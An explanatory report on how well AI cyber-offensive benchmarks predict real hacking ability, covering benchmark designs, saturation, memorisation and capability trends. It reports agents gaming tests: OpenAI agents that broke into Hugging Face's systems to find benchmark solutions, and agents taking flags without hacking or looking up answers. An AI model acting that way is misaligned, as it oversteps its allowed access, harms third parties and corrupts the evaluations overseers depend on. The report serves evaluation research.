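# When benchmark success predicts the real-world hacking ability of AI models, and when it fails

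## What cyber benchmarks test and what a real attack requires

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks used to measure how well an AI model can break into software or networks. AI developers run these benchmarks before releasing a model, governments run their own, and both use the scores to judge how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands. But it is unclear how well a high score predicts success in a real attack, because most of the tasks are small, simplified or based on old bugs, while real targets are large, in daily use and sometimes defended. The question has become urgent because the best scores on several benchmarks rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in about two years.

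AI developers' safety policies depend on whether benchmarks predict real-world hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the thresholds at which its members consider further safeguards. Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice. One of OpenAI's covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets". These thresholds concern real systems, but much of the evidence comes from tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, bases its measurement of offensive ability on 50 hacking puzzles and calls them "a meaningful proxy for cyber-offensive uplift", meaning the help a model would give an attacker.

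### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not yet know about it and so have no fix. Once a fix is released, security researchers call the vulnerability a one-day or N-day, and attackers can still exploit it on systems that have not installed the fix. Most benchmarks use N-days because an attempt is much easier to grade when the answer is already known.

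Finding a flaw and exploiting a known one are different skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains. Finding a flaw can mean reading through a codebase for a weak spot, while exploiting it means working out the precise input that turns the weak spot into, say, control of the program. A model can improve at one without improving much at the other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a clear advance in exploiting flaws. It could not conclude the same about finding them, partly because it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Even a real flaw may not enable an attack. The faulty code may not run in the version people deploy, an outsider's input may never reach it, or the flaw may lead to nothing an attacker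 wants, according to *FrontierCyber* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers.

Models do this work as agents, meaning they use tools over many steps to reach a goal. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop: the model reads its memory of the task so far and writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output is added to the memory for the next round. The software that runs this loop and supplies the tools and instructions, called the harness, can change the result. In one experiment in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stopped just short of a full exploit in a plain harness but completed it in OpenAI's own harness.

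The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million on its long ones, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One attempt at a long task cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

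### The tests, from puzzles to real products

The least realistic tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), puzzles that hide a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness. Cybench has 40 of them, from four competitions for professionals. The agent gets a description, some files and often the address of a small server, and it scores 1 if it recovers the flag and 0 if it does not. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the agent starts with eight files. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without help, the best models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The tasks leave out nearly everything that would surround the weakness in a production system, and the agent knows that a solution exists. Zhang and colleagues grant that a typical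 CTF shows one skill in isolation, but argue that well-chosen ones are still a fair proxy for real hacking.

More realistic benchmarks use real flaws, which the agent has to reproduce. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. The agent gets the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, including its type and rough location. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The programs contain extra checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program and report an error as soon as something goes wrong in memory. The description removes most of the search, and because a crash is enough, the benchmark doesn't test what an attacker could do with the flaw. There is a harder setting without the description, but the headline scores come from the easier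 one.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for web applications, using 40 flaws that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities rates as critical. A crash is only one of eight acceptable outcomes; others include reading protected files and logging in as the administrator. In the "one-day" setting, the agent gets the catalogue's description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting it does not, though the name is somewhat loose because the flaws have been public since 2024. The applications are all free and open-source and run in a sandbox, and the researchers confirmed in advance that each one could be exploited.

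Two benchmarks from May 2026 start where CyberGym stops. In ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026), the agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The agent proves this by retrieving a hidden flag, and a second AI checks that it used the intended flaw. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. With standard protections switched off and a limit of two hours per case, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 cases and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated the solved cases with the protections on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked.

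Lee and Brumley object that switching off protections changes the ability being measured. ExploitBench leaves them on. It covers 41 flaws in V8 and gives the agent the fix for each, which reveals where the flaw was. It awards partial credit on a scale of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and a program verifies each step. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw. The target is still the V8 engine alone, not a whole browser.

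Cyber ranges simulate a network instead of testing a single flaw. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which end with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The score is the number of steps completed, so partial progress counts. However, the agent starts with access to the network. AISI also notes that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that there is no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route.

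FrontierCyber, which Irregular introduced in the summer of 2026, is the closest of these benchmarks to a real attack. Its targets are actual products, including physical phones, routers and widely used databases, with their normal defences in place wherever the test set-up allows. Nobody has planted a flaw. The model gets a starting position and an objective, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about where to look, and a hidden string again confirms success. Irregular does not know the solutions either, so it has to estimate how hard each challenge is. Because the products change and flaws become public, it considers two models comparable only if they faced the same version of the test at the same time. FrontierCyber does not yet penalise models for setting off alarms, though Irregular lists this as a possible extension.

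### What an attacker has to do

A real attack starts earlier than any of these tests, when someone decides whom to attack and why. The attacker then studies the target, breaks in, and usually has to gain further access and move between machines before reaching anything of value, without being thrown out. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides this process into seven stages, and most benchmarks cover one or two. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) points out that capturing a flag or causing a crash does not show that the intruder could stay in the system.

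In 2025, people still did part of this work. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* discusses an espionage campaign labelled GTG-1002, in which a model helped with much of the intrusion while human operators chose the targets and made the key decisions. The operators also had to check the model's output, which included vulnerabilities that did not exist. Irregular concluded that models were good at well-bounded puzzles but poor at sustaining a strategy in an open-ended environment. That description was already dated by July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

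Six differences between tests and real attacks could decide whether a score carries over:

- The size of the target. Production code can run to millions of lines, and nobody supplies a description of the flaw.
- The length of the task. A CTF may take an expert minutes, while an intrusion can take days and fail at any step.
- Protections. Some tests switch them off, and the ExploitGym figures show how much that can matter.
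- Defenders. None of the tests described above has people trying to stop the attack.
- Unfamiliarity. If a flaw is public, the model may have read about it in training, and success then mixes reasoning with recall.
- A clear signal of success. A flag or a crash tells the agent that it is done, whereas someone reading source code for unknown flaws has to work out whether a suspicion is correct.

Some differences between benchmarks and real attacks make the benchmarks harder. A real attacker can try many targets, settle for the weakest, and use any flaw that works. But ExploitGym requires the model to use the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 cases, and 69 of those did not count because it had used a different flaw.

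### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This has happened to most of the older cyber benchmarks. In the table, the early figures come from the benchmarks' own papers, except Cybench's, which comes from Irregular. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos Preview completed Cybench. The other later figures come from a survey of published scores, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

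| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10% (early 2024) | 100% (2026) |
| CyberGym | about 20% (2025) | 84% (August 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 13% (March 2025) | 93% (August 2026) |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 17% (May 2026) | 25% (August 2026) |

The rows are less precise than they look. The later CVE-Bench score is for an OpenAI model, and OpenAI runs only 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that auditors found faults in the benchmark's original scoring, and that the 90% OpenAI reported in February 2026 came from the original version.

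A perfect score is not always possible. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to act on, and ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities can be fully exploited, even with protections off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 35% on ExploitGym, with six hours per case, is therefore roughly half of the highest possible score.

A saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, or compare smaller models. But it cannot show how far the strongest models go beyond it, so evaluators keep building harder ones. The CyberGym team released ExploitGym within a year, and then *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which follows a flaw from discovery to repair. The new tests do not last long either. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest range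 to last "for a lot longer" than it did. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that the company had judged the public benchmarks "useless" by late 2025. Armadin sells an alternative, but the scores at least support the claim that the benchmarks are saturated.

### What a score might predict

People who cite a benchmark score may be making any of three predictions. The most modest is that the model will also do well on another test. Anyone with access to a few models can check this by running both tests on them. If the scores match well, the tests measure something in common, though it might only be skill at taking tests.

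A stronger prediction is that the model will succeed against production systems. Benchmark scores could rank models correctly but still be badly wrong about their success rates against these systems. For example, the model with the higher score might also be better at real attacks, while both models fail at nearly all of them.

The strongest prediction someone could make from a benchmark score is how much harm a model will cause in the world. That harm depends on many things no benchmark measures, such as who can use the model, what they want, and how fast defenders install fixes. The Frontier Model Forum lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question, and AISI calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

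Strictly speaking, transfer means predicting from a model's benchmark score how often it will succeed against a particular kind of production system with the same harness and token budget. It also means identifying which differences between the benchmark and those systems account for the gap between the two success rates.

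## The view that benchmarks overstate real capability

Critics of cyber benchmarks think the scores make AI models look more dangerous than they are. Some doubt that success on a test carries over to real targets. Others leave that question open and argue that a model's skill is only one factor in how much harm it does. Critics often treat these objections as one, although they need different evidence.

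### Skill is only part of the risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object to papers that treat success on a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. Measuring models' capabilities alone, they write, "cannot tell you about the risks they pose". A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and tests whether a model can carry it out, but frequency also depends on whether attackers would choose to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect that choice to depend on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them hit more targets at once, works without much expertise and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, and on whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible or only speeds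 up old ones.

Their main example is phishing. Language models write fluent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Another count of phishing dropped sharply once a provider of free domain names shut down. If the shutdown caused the drop, writing the emails was probably never the hard part of phishing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own small test, with 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to answer at least 90% of them and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the answers mostly sped up known techniques for people who were already skilled. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published in spring 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that attackers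 were mainly using AI to do familiar things faster, and that the gap between the laboratory and what they deployed "remains significant, for now".

The "moderate" rating is a judgement, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework has no method for turning the factors into a number. They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, which would be a reason to keep measuring all of them. The models they tested are long out of date. Their distinction between skill and harm still holds, but it means their argument can't show that a score overstates what a model is *able* to do.

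### The critics of Mythos Preview

Doubts about ability itself became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic had published neither a comparison with existing security tools nor a rate of false positives, meaning reports of flaws that don't exist. She said that withholding the model "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

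Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had switched off one of the Firefox browser's main protections, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that an earlier model had already found the Firefox flaws in question. But in an earlier post, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus wrote that Mythos "may wreak havoc" even if it was unreliable.

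In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport describes a rise in score from 66.6% to 83.1% on a well-known benchmark as "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap". But the failure rate roughly halved. Newport also warns that developers can tune their models to pass such tests, so it is odd to use one as evidence that the improvement was small.

The evidence critics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, isolated the faulty code, and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted the easier flaw, but only one fully worked out the harder one. Fort says explicitly that this doesn't show such models could find and exploit the flaws on their own, but people who quoted him often left that out. A reader pointed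 out in the comments that Newport had counted the experiment twice, once under Fort's name and once through a post by the head of Hugging Face.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester's review of the debate, reports that Semgrep, another security company, ran a harder version of the test. Semgrep gave models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the whole files that contained the two flaws, and none found either flaw. AISLE replied in *System Over Model* that its scanner had repeatedly found the easier flaw with small models and no hand-picked code. So small models can apparently find that flaw if someone builds a good search around them. The penetration tester notes that AISLE doesn't claim the same for the harder flaw.

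As an argument about Mythos, AISLE's experiment is weak. It works better as an argument about benchmarks, because many benchmarks also hand the model a hint about where to look, and here even very small models passed once they had one. The general case against benchmarks rests on four claims:

- Every task has a solution, and the model knows it.
- A flag or a crash shows the model that it has succeeded.
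- The model can sometimes score without using the skill that the test is supposed to measure.
- The solution may be in the training data.

### Knowing that there is something to find

After Fort published his results, a reader noticed that one of the small models still reported the flaw when given the repaired code. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time. Only one correctly cleared the repaired code every time, and three never cleared it. Khlaaf's question about false positives matters because a benchmark made only of faulty code would have given all six models full marks, including the three that reported a flaw in every run on both versions.

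Better models with better tools can avoid this failure. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) had agents sort real warnings from false ones. On five open-source projects, the agent reached 95.5% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. But conventional scanning software had raised the warnings, so the agent again did not have to search for flaws itself.

For exploitation the hint matters less: even with the flaw handed to them, the models tested on ExploitGym failed on most cases.

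The job also determines whether a clear signal of success makes a test unrealistic. Intruders can usually tell when they have got into a machine, but people checking whether code is now safe often can't be sure, and models are bad at judging this. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, checked 12 cases in which an agent claimed to have completely repaired a flaw in nonpublic software, and nine of the repairs got less than full marks.

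### Flags without hacking

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. A test should cover the whole skill, not just the part that is easy to measure. Its scores should correlate with success outside the test, and with related measures but not with unrelated ones. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which almost half of the AI benchmarks came with neither evidence nor an argument for their construct validity. *Beam Model Technical Report* defends its 50 puzzles on the grounds that they demand autonomy and cover a task from start to finish. This helps establish coverage, but it doesn't show whether a model that solves more puzzles would break into more real systems.

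More basically, a model should have to hack to pass a hacking test. Milner, Shao and colleagues (August 2026) checked this in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, using the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. Their software turns each log into an ordered list of actions and results, and AI judges label each action with a stage of a professional security test, such as gathering information or exploitation. The software counts a solution as genuine if the first action that really attacks the target comes before the flag first appears.

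Two models from different developers judged the runs. When a flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, humans decided how it had got there. Security researchers re-judged 92 runs without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without a demonstrated attack.

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered the flag | Genuine share of those flags | Attempts that reached exploitation |
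|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 91% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 70% |

These are medians across the six models. The Cybench recovery rate is far below Mythos Preview's perfect score, but Milner and colleagues tested other models and stopped each attempt once it had cost $3.

Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 73% followed a real attack. In another 11%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning and human reviewers accepted the derivation, which is arguably a fair way to solve a puzzle. The remaining 16% lacked support. Genuine runs reached the exploitation stage 89% of the time, compared with 42% for shortcut runs. The method partly causes this gap, because a run needs a visible attack to count as genuine. A less circular difference is that 25% of shortcut runs included a write-up of the results, compared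 with 2% of genuine runs.

Memorised answers were a small part of the problem. In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without attacking anything. Only 17 flags came from memory or from a solution found elsewhere. Exposed flags are a fault in the puzzles, and probably easier to fix than memorisation. A shortcut also doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill. In both of the shortcut runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail, a network failure had cut the agent off from its target.

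Between 16% and 27% of the successes should not count, depending on how one treats the derivations. That share is too small to make a weak model look strong, but it can change which model ranks first. When Milner and colleagues ranked the models again using only flags that followed an attack, the correlation with the old ranking was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. On Hack The Box, the correlation was about zero.

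Cheating on a benchmark occasionally takes more skill than solving it. Heldt and colleagues recount that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for benchmark solutions, exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities along the way. Any benchmark score obtained like that would be meaningless, even though the break-in showed real hacking ability.

### Answers in the training data

A log can show that an agent looked up a solution, but it won't always show whether the model memorized it in training. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) therefore compared puzzles from 2017 to 2023, many of which had published solutions, with new ones from five live contests in 2025. On average, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones.

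The old puzzles may have been easier. The two groups of contests had similar difficulty ratings, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. In a further experiment, they told the agents not to use prior knowledge of the puzzle, and the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This drop is hard to interpret because a model may be unable to follow such an instruction, or may hold back legitimate knowledge as well. The three models ranked in the same order on the old and new puzzles, so the old puzzles at least gave the correct ranking.

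Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites an analysis of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked tasks. But *Sifting the Noise* found no sign of memorisation. When its three models saw only the file names from a public benchmark, they guessed which files were vulnerable no better than chance. And the 95.5% result came from flaws 10 to 12 months newer than the model's known training cutoff.

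A natural check is to compare results on flaws from before and after that date. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) explains that its own benchmark has too few recent flaws for this, only three. Pooling the results of many models wouldn't help, because it would count the same three flaws repeatedly and confuse the effect of their age with that of their difficulty.

Heldt and colleagues tested models in five software environments, using flaws with no public description or fix. Four environments contain flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unfixed. The fifth is a variant of a protocol that they constructed. Seven combinations of model and harness tried to exploit the flaws and, separately, to repair them, and a program scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average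 score for attacks, 0.60, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.04. The researchers also tested three other models on 209 publicly disclosed flaws, of which GPT-5.5 exploited 201 (96%), Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161.

It is tempting to subtract 0.60 from 0.96 and call the difference the effect of prior exposure. But the two sets of results differ in almost everything else:

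- **Scoring.** On the disclosed flaws an attack either passed or failed. On the nonpublic ones it could earn partial credit, so 0.60 doesn't mean that Opus 5 succeeded 60% of the time.
- **Tasks.** The disclosed flaws all concern memory safety, and the agent got a crash report for each. The researchers chose the nonpublic software because they knew it well, and it may be harder or easier.
- **Systems.** No model appears in both sets.

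To isolate the effect of exposure, someone would have to run the same systems on flaws of similar difficulty, with the same scoring, and vary only whether the flaw was public.

The nonpublic results do support the sceptics in another way. Heldt and colleagues chose their systems for doing well on earlier security benchmarks, yet the attack scores ranged from almost zero to 0.60. A good benchmark record evidently did not guarantee good results on these flaws, although differences in harness and budget may explain some of the spread.

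### Private and live tests

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that testers should keep their tasks private or use new ones each time. This removes most of the exposure problem, though Heldt and colleagues note that a flaw without a published solution could still be in the training data. Strong models also do well on some of these tests, and Opus 5's 0.60 is hard to attribute to memory alone. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their agent captured 41 of 45 flags in Neurogrid, a live contest for AI teams, and solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest that also included humans. Their company, Alias Robotics, develops the agent, but the contest results are public.

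Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose own victories led them to ask "what are CTFs actually measuring?", want to replace CTFs with contests in which each team attacks the others while defending its own systems. An earlier paper from the same company, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), found that models scored about 70% on security questions but only 20–40% in contests of this kind. The difference between the two scores isn't meaningful as a measurement, but knowing about attacks is clearly not the same as carrying them out against an opponent.

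If critics who argue this way discard every test as soon as models pass it, no result could count against their view. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at least name the kind of test they would take more seriously, and Khlaaf asked for things that Anthropic could have published.

Private tests worsen one of the problems Khlaaf complains about, though, because outsiders can't check results on tasks they can't see. Heldt and colleagues have published anonymised scores but are withholding the code, the exploit instructions and the agents' logs, since these would reveal flaws that haven't been fixed. They offer other researchers controlled access instead.

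## The view that benchmark gains carry over to real systems

Many people who rely on benchmark scores accept most of the critics' points. They think the scores are a usable guide after a correction, but they don't expect a model that solves 80% of a benchmark to succeed in 80% of real attacks. The correction can be a discount because real targets are harder, or a delay between when the best model can do something in a test and when attackers can do it with the models available to them.

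*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, discounts benchmark results when predicting real-world performance. Dean assumed that a model that solved every Cybench task, including the one that took the fastest team 25 hours, would complete half of the real hacking tasks that take a top team five hours. Contest puzzles always have a solution, whereas Dean guessed that on an ordinary job a team would have to try about five approaches before one worked. The discount is explicit, but nobody has measured the factor of five.

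In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, lag behind closed ones. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, also lagged further behind on the ranges. GLM-5.2 beat it on both kinds of test, so the order of the two models carried over to the harder test even though their lag behind closed models grew. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. If the lag grows again between the ranges and real networks, defenders have more time than the four-month estimate suggests.

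The size of the gap between models can depend on the measure, even within one test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, another open model, on the 32-step range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60% as far as the leading American models, which reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Kimi K3 is behind on both measures, so people who hold this view trust the order of the models, and how fast they improve, more than any particular score.

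One reason to expect models' benchmark ranking to carry over to real systems is that hacking skill may come largely from general ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which would also help on real targets. But the ranking isn't always stable. Milner and colleagues found that it changed when they left out flags obtained without an attack.

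### Epoch AI's index

A single benchmark can be saturated, faulty or unusually easy for one model, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index in June 2026. It adapted the method it uses for its general capabilities index, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models even if they have few tests in common, much as examiners can compare students who sat different papers.

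The component tests include Cybench, CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's puzzles and ranges, and several that AI developers run privately. Epoch AI took the scores from leaderboards and developers' reports, and read some off published charts. It corrected for tasks that no model can solve, for example by treating 65% as full marks on ExploitGym. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

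Most of the benchmarks count only success on the first attempt, but OpenAI's own ranges count success in any of 16 attempts. This difference has little effect on comparisons between models as long as each benchmark scores every model the same way. But it means that a value on the index doesn't correspond to any success rate, on tests or elsewhere, so the index can only show order and trend.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best models' index values since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. The index provides little evidence about how well models find flaws. Companies reported more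 flaws after getting Mythos Preview, but they were also spending much more on the search, so the rise couldn't show whether the model was better at finding them.

The index helped explain a dispute over which model was better. On 30 April 2026, AISI published results for GPT-5.5. On AISI's hardest puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

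However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that Anthropic shared in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in a later round, the newer version completed the same range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Both sides had been right about the version they had in mind. The confusion lasted longer because several other tests were saturated.

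### Time horizons

An index value means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a more intuitive measure for software tasks: the time horizon, or the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. The method has four steps:

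1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert. Peters used 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from single commands that take a second to the 25-hour Cybench puzzle.
2. Run each model on the tasks and record which ones it completes.
3. Fit a curve for each model that gives its chance of success at each task length. The formula is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β))). Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The logarithm of the human time stands in for β. When β equals θ, P is exactly 50%, and the corresponding task length is the model's horizon.
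4. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. The doubling time is the number of months in which the curve doubles.

An evaluator can also require a higher success rate, such as 80%. The 80% horizon is the point at which β equals θ − (ln 4)/*a*, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter if the success rate falls slowly as tasks get harder.

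Peters found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and a doubling time of about five months. This was a hobby project, and Peters acknowledged its weaknesses. AI helped estimate most of the human times, each model got one attempt per task, and the solutions to many tasks were probably in the training data. Peters several times caught models searching the web for solutions. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) adds that all the longer tasks were CTFs.

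Two newer estimates use better data. One is from Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of Peters's project, and the other is from AISI in May 2026.

| | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 | AISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of human times | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Study with ten security professionals | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
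| Limit per attempt | 15–25 actions on the CTFs | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Required success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Example horizon | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Recent doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |

The Lyptus figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, or about two years at Peters's rate, but the models that reached three hours came out only about eight months after those that reached six minutes. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the new tasks, human times and limits, although faster progress may account for some of it. The level changed about thirtyfold with the set-up, but the two studies' doubling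 times are within a month of each other, as people who hold this view would predict.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time has also fallen, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether progress had permanently sped up.

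Part of the reason is the lack of data on long tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and human experts have been timed on few of them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit, which it keeps low partly so that models fail often enough to be measured. Fitting a curve to estimate the horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and almost none of the long tasks met that condition, so the result for the strongest models is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

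### From a score to a risk

A government still can't tell from a three-hour horizon how much damage to expect. Google DeepMind and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have both tried to solve this problem.

DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger is a steep fall in the cost of attacks. For example, finding an unknown flaw can take skilled analysts months, which has kept many attackers out. A model that did most of this work would lower that barrier.

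They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven typical kinds of attack, chosen with the help of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each kind, they look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, labour or expertise or are hardest to repeat against many targets, and test models on those stages. In principle, they can weight the savings at each stage by how common or critical it is and add them up into a single "cost differential score".

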